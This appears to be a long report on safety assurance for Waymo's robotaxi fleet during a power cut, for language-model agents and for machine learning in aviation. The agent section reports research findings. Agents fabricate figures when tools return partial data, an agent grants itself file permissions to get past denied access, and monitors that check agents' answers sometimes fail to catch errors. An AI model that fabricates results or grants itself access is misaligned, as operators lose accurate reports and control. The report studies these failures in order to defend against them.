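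A calculation with made-up numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. If 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, together they can handle 40. At 20 requests a minute there is no backlog, and at 35 hardly any. At 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait over seven minutes. This may be why the first five hours went smoothly, though Waymo doesn't explain why requests jumped at about 5 p.m.

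The congestion then made the problem worse. Fortune (2025) quotes a resident who saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, workers may have to move the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

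Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. Waymo notes that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and some resulted from ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars by hand. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials counted more than 60 of these.

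The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city admits its records can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, but it thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

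### A common cause

Engineers will badly underestimate the risk of a backlog if they assume that cars' requests for help are independent of one another. Suppose each of 800 cars is waiting for an answer 0.5% of the time, so that on average four are waiting at any moment. If the requests were independent, the chance of finding more than 40 cars waiting at once would be less than 10⁻²⁶. This calculation doesn't apply during a power cut, which can trigger requests from hundreds of cars at the same time.

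This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut gave all the cars the same problem and they all relied on the same remote workers. The rule telling an uncertain car to wait for an answer was a systematic fault, dormant until enough cars followed it at once. With a few dozen cars, the rule might never have caused trouble, so the growth of the fleet changed how safe the system was even where the software in each car stayed the same. Waymo introduced its confirmation procedures as a precaution early in the service, and now says it is adapting them to its current scale.

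Stopping was also the wrong fallback, because a fleet of cars waiting at intersections can block ambulances and buses. Waiting is usually safer than guessing when a single car can't determine whether to proceed.

Waymo's mileage could hardly have revealed this problem. The safety statistics count crashes, so they don't include the delay to the ambulance. Even if Waymo had counted stops, only those during large power cuts would have been relevant, and there had been very few such cuts. Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages, but that doesn't show that the remote workers can cope with a large one.

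There had been other warnings. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, published by Mexico Business News, reports that city officials had also documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and blocking traffic before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in 2023. It also quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who said the number of cars involved had overwhelmed Waymo's capacity to respond.

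### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Its product director told the city in March 2026 that cars in such a region don't need to ask for help at dark lights.

This removes the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check when the car is unsure. It works only if Waymo marks the right region in time, and it applies only to traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Each event affected many cars at once, and the fix for dark traffic lights did not help.

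Waymo stopped its whole San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This narrows the operating domain to exclude conditions the fleet can't handle. It is probably the safest response, but it works only for events that someone can forecast, and power cuts and earthquakes usually come without warning.

### What the regulators did

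At a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many of its cars had stopped, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the figures three weeks later, but argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans suited to each fleet's size, and to make companies test them with local agencies in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road.

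The DMV adopted new rules in April. They are described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and include these requirements:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.
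- Remote workers must meet standards for training and qualifications.
- Companies must report cases in which a car becomes immobilised.
- Manufacturers must prepare a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations.

The DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

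A 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would clearly break the first rule. But the rule can't be used to check in advance whether a company has enough staff for a citywide emergency. The second rule could add to the load. If officials closed a third of the city during a power cut, hundreds of cars would have to cross dark intersections at the same time to get out.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. A bill before the California Legislature, SB 1246, would require technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. San Francisco's mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies after the trouble on 4 July, according to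 ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

The CPUC has moved more slowly. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued in September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar matters, and has no section on power cuts or emergency plans. In August, commission staff had approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new type of vehicle, as recorded in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

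### Hazards without a broken part

The December failure could happen without any part of a car breaking, so ISO 26262, with its targets for random hardware faults, hardly applies. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as when a camera can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the camera's weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition that turns it into a hazard.

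ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also look for unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving in varied conditions or generating unusual combinations in simulation. They cannot confirm that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough.

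ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements for trained networks, the quality of their training data, and how to test and monitor them. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

### Safety cases

UL 4600, which first appeared in 2020 and of which Koopman was the main author, is a standard for the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim down into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. For dark traffic lights, part of it might look like this:

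- **Claim:** the cars pose no unreasonable risk when traffic lights fail.
- **First supporting claim:** a car recognises a dark light and treats it as a four-way stop. The evidence is track tests and records of real crossings.
- **Second supporting claim:** a car that is unsure gets an answer from a remote worker before it causes an obstruction. The evidence is a log of response times.

The log would have looked fine until 20 December, because it came from days when few cars sent requests at the same time. A good assessor would therefore ask how many requests the workers can handle, and how many a large power cut would produce. UL 4600 helps by listing many topics that a safety case has to address, including the people and infrastructure the vehicle relies on. But it doesn't set a pass mark, and the safety case can still contain a wrong assumption that nobody questions.

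Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether a system is ready for the road. It also reports that an independent audit found its remote-assistance programme in line with industry best practice. Such an audit is a conformity assessment, and it provides little evidence of how the programme would perform in a citywide emergency unless the auditors checked its performance under that load.

### The UN regulation

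The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, No. 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). New UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force, so this one will probably apply from early 2027.

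A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, has similar contents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, write a safety case, test in simulation and on tracks and real roads, and monitor the vehicles after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft set no single performance threshold for all vehicles. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

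This flexibility is reasonable, because a fixed list of tests would soon become outdated and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. But approval then depends heavily on how well the authority examines the safety case. Regulation No. 185 wouldn't have bound Waymo in San Francisco, since the United States isn't a party to the agreement under which the UN issues such regulations.

### Would any of them have required the test?

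Probably none of these documents would have explicitly required a test with hundreds of cars, a citywide power cut and a limited number of remote workers.

| Document | Test of one car at a dark traffic light | Test of the whole fleet in a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No, because no part is broken | No |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, if the engineers list it as a triggering condition | Only if they treat remote assistance as part of the function |
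| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, as far as a trained network has to recognise the light | No |
| UL 4600 | Yes, or other evidence | Not by name, but the safety case should address it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Probably, as part of showing that the car can handle its operating domain | Not by name, but the authority could ask for it |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the least relevant of the newer documents, because the networks seem to have recognised most dark traffic lights correctly. ISO 21448 is more relevant, since a confirmation rule that doesn't scale is a weakness in the specification. But analysis under it usually covers one vehicle, and a single vehicle at a dark light would have passed. UL 4600 is the most relevant because it also covers the support that a vehicle needs in service, but someone would still have had to anticipate the power cut.

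A large power cut wasn't hard to foresee in a city with a history of earthquakes. Testing for one would also have taken few resources. Engineers could have simulated 800 cars in an area without working traffic lights, used the real rate of confirmation requests at dark signals, and measured how the queue of requests grew. San Francisco's proposed joint exercises would raise similar questions, since the fire department would want to know what happens to the cars in a power cut.

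## Language-model agents: repeated runs and injected faults

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in steps. At each step, a language model reads what has happened so far and either calls a tool, such as a database or a web search, or gives its final answer. Companies already use agents for programming and customer service. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to use them in power grids, vehicles, supercomputers and communication networks.

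A tester can give an agent the same task a thousand times, which is much cheaper than driving a car millions of miles. But most benchmarks run each task once and report the average success rate, which is a poor measure of reliability.

### Eight runs in a row

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would have to succeed on 98.7% of runs. To have a 90% chance of a thousand in a row, it could fail only about once in 9,500 runs.

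Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) cites earlier results in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts reached only 25% when they had to succeed repeatedly. Pass@k, the probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts, suits a programmer who can try eight versions and keep the one that works, but not a grid operator, who cannot discard a failed action.

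Two agents can have the same average and very different values of pass^k:

| | Success on each task | Average success | Chance of eight out of eight, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Agent B | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Agent B is easier to use safely because engineers can find the tasks it fails on and avoid giving it those tasks, whereas agent A can fail on any task. However, a majority vote over three runs raises agent A's success rate to 97%. It doesn't help agent B, which makes the same mistakes every time.

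METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It published new figures in November 2026. At a 50% success rate, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.4%. A long time horizon therefore shows that a model can do hard tasks, but not that it can do them reliably.

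### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They define twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
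| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how mild the violations are |

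For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0.36 when it succeeds in four runs out of five. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because the metric is meant to separate reliability from ability. The robustness metrics are ratios, so if paraphrasing cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

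They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. That benchmark had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then disturbed the tests in three ways:

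- **Prompts:** they used five paraphrases of each task, written by a language model in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
- **Environment:** they renamed data fields and changed formats, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
- **Tools:** they injected a fault into 20% of calls. Of these faults, 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and 10% were truncated, malformed or empty replies.

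Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all models. From run to run, the agents chose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. But a weak model that fails every time also gets a high consistency score.

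Paraphrasing hurt some models much more than others, especially on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This matters because many safety plans rely on an agent to recognise difficult cases and hand them to a person.

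Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software, not the agent, retries each faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults remain after these retries. The agent therefore receives a failure in about 2% of calls and bad data in about 0.2%.

These high scores also flatten the overall trend, because a score already near 1 can't rise much. The weak progress in consistency is better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy.

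Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like agents A and B, unless that accuracy is 100%. This is their reply to the objection that reliability needs no separate measurement because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

All three companies have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Later experiments have focused on broken tools and mostly used smaller or older models, so the newest models may do better than the results below suggest.

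### Nine ways to break a tool

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They broke one tool call in each run, but designed every task so that there was another route to the answer. Four agents completed 2,100 such runs:

| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
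| Incomplete data | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stops with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
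| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

A fabricated answer is a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presents as fact. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. An honest failure, in which the agent reports that the data are unavailable or gives no result, is much safer because someone can respond to the failure.

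The best agent, DeepSeek-V4, was correct in 67.6% of runs and fabricated in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their analysis supports this, but the fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so most of the variation comes from something else.

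The table doesn't separate mistakes that the faults caused from those the agents would have made anyway. A second experiment separated them better by breaking the same call each time and varying only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when the tool refused access. They rarely questioned the partial data. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed replies, they repeated the call at most once.

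Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with incomplete data, since an agent can't apply the instruction to a gap it hasn't detected. A monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code worked better. The code checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output, and recalculated totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell to 10.8%. With incomplete data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If an agent receives half the rows and adds them correctly, the total matches the data it received, so a monitor that sees the same data can't detect the mistake.

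Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice faults. Six models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the reply contained an error message, and in 58.8% when it contained a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tested it on.

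Kraishan's experiment also shows why testers should repeat the fault-free runs. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model left the system in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. With an injected timeout, the figure was 59.6%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Only removing a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%. A tester who compared each faulty run with a single fault-free run could easily have blamed the timeout for differences that also occur without it.

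In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed an average of 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned poor data. In Iannillo and Owotogbe's *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when many of the injected faults were permanent. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion. Gupta's agents, by contrast, still succeeded in about 96% of runs with a mix of mostly temporary faults.

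The fault model is probably the main reason for the spread, though the tasks and models also differed. Faults can also start in the chip that runs the model and lead to malformed tool calls. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of these calls.

### When the reply gets lost

A lost reply is more dangerous when the agent is changing something. Suppose an agent tells a pump to add ten litres of coolant, and the connection drops before the pump confirms. If the agent retries, the pump may add twenty litres in total, but if it doesn't, the pump may have added none.

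A standard remedy, called idempotency, is to give each request an identifier and have the receiver ignore repeats. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this and other safeguards on a program that carries out agents' actions, such as updating a support ticket. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses while injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

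With all the safeguards, none of 200 crashed or repeated requests took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 in each simpler version. The program also needed to check the target system to find out what had happened. Without that step, it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 cases where it crashed just after acting. However, the full version handled about a seventh as many requests as the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its records properly.

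No language model ran during these trials, so the results apply only to the software around the model. That is also encouraging, because engineers can build and test that software with ordinary methods, whichever model they use.

### Methods from older engineering

Pan and colleagues adapt three established methods to AI. The first is failure-mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail, then look for the causes, warning signs and controls for each. Their version has four levels, illustrated here with one example each:

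| Level | Failure | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model makes an unsupported claim | Missing or contradictory sources | Check the source before using the claim |
| Operating loop | The agent relies on outdated memory | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Let stored information expire |
| Conduct | The agent takes an unsafe action | It attempts a destructive command | Limit its permissions and check each action independently |
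| Network and governance | Agents lose a critical fact when they summarise for each other | Facts disappear after a handover | Pass on the source text and reduce handovers |

The second method is accelerated testing. A manufacturer might run a lamp hot for weeks to learn how it will age over years. For an AI system, testers can increase the number of tasks per hour, use harder inputs, or make the environment worse, for example with tool faults. Physics provides a formula for converting the lamp's hours at high temperature into hours of normal use, but there is no comparable formula for converting a hundred misleading documents into a year of an agent's service. Like other stress tests, accelerated tests can therefore find an agent's weaknesses but can't estimate its failure rate.

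The third is reliability growth, which tracks whether failures become rarer as engineers make repairs. Pan and colleagues demonstrate it with test drives in California from December 2017 to November 2019, counting each time a car left autonomous mode. For each manufacturer, they model the expected number of such events in month t as

exp(α + βt) × miles driven

A negative β means the rate per mile is falling. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month. Waymo's fell by about 2%, but its monthly counts varied so much that the true trend could have been flat.

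The calculation works because the companies recorded their mileage. For agents, the equivalent would be hours of work or number of tool calls, but public incident reports rarely include either, so we usually can't calculate a failure rate from them.

All three methods become less reliable when the system changes during the assessment, because the evidence covers only the configuration tested. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks a day, and its operator wants to show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. By the rule of three, this takes 3,000 tasks without a failure, or 30 days. If the supplier updates the model every month, it will replace the tested version at about the time the operator has enough evidence.

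The problem is worse for systems that modify themselves. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change the system keeps as a repair, with a version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. They want a person to approve any change with serious consequences. They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

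An even more basic difficulty, according to Rabanser and colleagues, is that nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure for general-purpose agents, what mix of tasks to expect or which operating conditions apply. It may be unclear, for instance, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent a narrow job, but that also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

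### Agents in critical systems

The proposals from 2026 mostly accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong, and try to limit the damage. Pan and colleagues recommend describing its work as carefully as a junior operator's, while giving it no more authority than an untrusted computer account. Every command goes through an independent gate that the agent can't switch off. Fixed rules block forbidden actions, and a monitor checks for sequences whose individual steps seem harmless but that don't fit the task. At first, the agent does only work that a person confirms, such as finding records of similar failures. Irreversible actions stay blocked until the controls have proved reliable in service.

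Kaynar and colleagues' experiment shows why the gate has to be outside the agent. When they let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the permission-denied tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery on a benchmark, but an agent that grants itself access to whatever it finds locked would be a serious hazard in a power station.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes deciding AI's role separately for each piece of work. If a program can check the result, AI may produce it. If the same kind of task recurs often enough, a statistical test can set the threshold for accepting results. Other work goes to an authorised person, stays with established software, or involves no AI.

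Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 tasks. AI wrote the program that defined the shape, and it passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise, so they went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically. This is a sensible way to handle missing evidence. But it is one case, run by the framework's author, and it concerns design work, where there is time to check, while an agent controlling a live system may have only seconds.

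Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for agents, similar to the schemes in aviation and the car industry, but their framework is still an outline. They found the same gaps in all four fields they surveyed, including a lack of standard tests, adequate human oversight, and safety guarantees under unfamiliar conditions.

Gates and human approval both have weaknesses. A gate can only enforce rules that someone has written down, and Tan stresses that a result can pass every check and still miss what the engineers needed. A gate also needs correct data, and a faulty sensor can give the same wrong data to both the gate and the agent. On human approval, Tan cites research showing that even experts tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems, and that training alone doesn't prevent this.

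A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a gate could achieve. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and the gate misses one in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, one in a million of the agent's commands is dangerous and gets through. At ten commands an hour, that is 10⁻⁵ dangerous commands per hour, which is only just at the boundary of SIL 1, the least strict level in IEC 61508.

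Engineers can test the gate by writing 3,000 dangerous commands and checking that it blocks all of them, without waiting for the agent to produce them. But the result holds in service only if those commands resemble the agent's real mistakes. Engineers will probably write plenty of commands that break an obvious limit, and too few that look reasonable because the data behind them are wrong.

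## Aviation: how regulators plan to approve machine learning

Aviation regulators already approve software whose failure rate nobody can measure, mainly by checking how the manufacturer specified, wrote and tested it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have not finished their rules for trained neural networks, but both plan to approve the networks in much the same way, beginning with functions whose failure would not cause a crash.

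### Why the existing rules do not fit

Aircraft makers follow the standards ARP4754 for whole systems and DO-178C for software. Engineers work out how bad the failure of a function would be. They then assign each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how strict the development process has to be.

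Under DO-178C, engineers break down a software requirement, such as warning the crew when the aircraft descends too fast, until it is detailed enough to program. They record which lines of code fulfil it. A line that traces back to no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody asked for. The engineers also measure which code their tests run. If part of the code never runs, either a test is missing or the code is unnecessary.

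Tracing code to requirements and measuring test coverage don't work as checks on a trained network. The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfils. Test coverage doesn't help either, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

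### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's replacement for tracing code is learning assurance. It consists of planned steps to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must also meet its requirements and cope with new and disturbed inputs. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out objectives for this, but describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance. One of its use cases is a camera system that guides a landing, which can serve as an illustration:

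1. **Operating domain.** Engineers state the conditions in which the network has to work, such as the types of runway, the distances, the light and the weather.
2. **Data requirements.** They specify what the images have to cover and how accurate the labels must be, then check the data against this. They keep separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. **Training.** They choose performance measures and document the process, so that an auditor can trace how each version of the model came about. They also try to put a number on how much worse the network might do on new images, and check that a small change in the training data does not produce a very different network.
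4. **Verification of the trained model.** They measure its performance on independent data, check that small changes to an image do not upset it, and try unusual or adverse cases.
5. **Verification on the target hardware.** They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, document every change, and show that the conversion has not made it worse. After that they test it as part of the whole system.

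The approved network is then frozen. If the manufacturer later changes the computer or the development software, it has to work out which objectives it must meet again.

EASA also wants developers and investigators to be able to understand why the network gave a certain output, and pilots to have enough information to know when to rely on it. Where nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects additional safety measures. The system must also record data so that the manufacturer can monitor it in service and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

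### The AI levels

EASA sorts applications by how the AI and the human share the work. These are the levels as EASA (2026) defined them for a conference of aviation authorities, with made-up examples:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The system marks the runway on a display, and the pilot lands |
| 2. Human-AI teaming | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | The system steers towards the runway, and the pilot can take over |
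| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone lands with nobody watching |

There is also a Level 0, for automation that merely processes information and has no link to a decision.

The AI level is separate from the assurance level. A system that only assists the pilot can still be dangerous if the pilot has no other way to notice its mistake. EASA therefore limits both levels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks at assurance level C or below, trained before delivery on labelled examples.

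### The MLEAP project

EASA's objectives are easier to write than to meet. To find methods that work, the EU funded a two-year project called MLEAP, which ended in May 2024 and had a budget of about €1.46 million, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Three organisations carried it out: Airbus Protect, a subsidiary of the aircraft maker; LNE, France's national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a French software company. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports the results for three applications:

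- A speech recogniser that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions. The target was a word error rate of at most 10%, counting wrong, missing and extra words.
- A vision system that finds dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks imitate a table.

Numalis sells Saimple, a tool for verifying robustness, and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 standards, so it had a commercial interest in the project's conclusions about such tools. The consortium discloses this and also reports where the tools failed.

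#### Do the data represent the real world?

The MLEAP Consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for checking whether a data set is complete and representative. It identified over 15 factors that matter, but none of the tools it tried could isolate even a few of them. It concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert interpretation. For speech, the tests gave no helpful results. Measuring what is missing from a data set is difficult because it requires knowing everything the data set should cover.

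Airbus's speech recognition model was trained on recordings made at French airports. On test recordings from the same collection, its word error rate was 11.4%, close to the target. On a public collection with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian accents, it was 91.1%. A general speech model with extra training on Czech recordings had error rates of 34.6% and 36.3% on the same two tests. Testing only on Airbus's data would therefore have favoured the Airbus model, even though it was nearly useless on the public collection.

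#### What a generalisation bound promises

A network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, and EASA's objectives call for a quantified limit on this gap. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee of the form

average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + gap

The guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, provided that the new data come from the same source as the training data. In the simplest textbook version, the gap is

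√((ln M + ln 20) / 2N)

N is the number of independent training examples, and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The 20 comes from the 5% chance that the guarantee fails. A large M makes the gap bigger because, with enough networks to choose from, one of them is likely to fit the training data by luck.

For a real network, M is very large. The damage detector has about 7 million weights. If each has 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 224 million possible networks, and ln M is about 155 million. With 10,000 training images, the formula gives a gap of about 88. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but uninformative, or "vacuous" as specialists call it. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take nearly 800 billion images.

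Researchers have developed better bounds that account for factors such as the size of the weights or how much training changed them. The consortium first tested several on six networks that sort small pictures of clothes into ten classes. It measured error as a loss, which is 2.3 for a network that gives every class the same probability. The actual gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. The best bound after training was 1.2, and the worst was 147.

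A smaller network, with about 425,000 weights, lowered one bound to 0.54, but its accuracy was 89%, compared with 91% for the original. A manufacturer that chose a network by its guaranteed bounds would therefore have picked the slightly less accurate one.

The consortium then calculated four bounds for each aviation application. A useful value would be well below 1:

| Application | Weights | Four bounds before training | The same bounds after training |
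|---|---|---|---|
| Damage detection | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The bounds are tight only for ACAS Xu, where they are least needed because engineers can compare the network with its table entry by entry. The consortium adds that even a tight bound on the scores does not ensure the right advisory. If the two best scores differ by 1%, errors of slightly more than half a percent in opposite directions would swap them.

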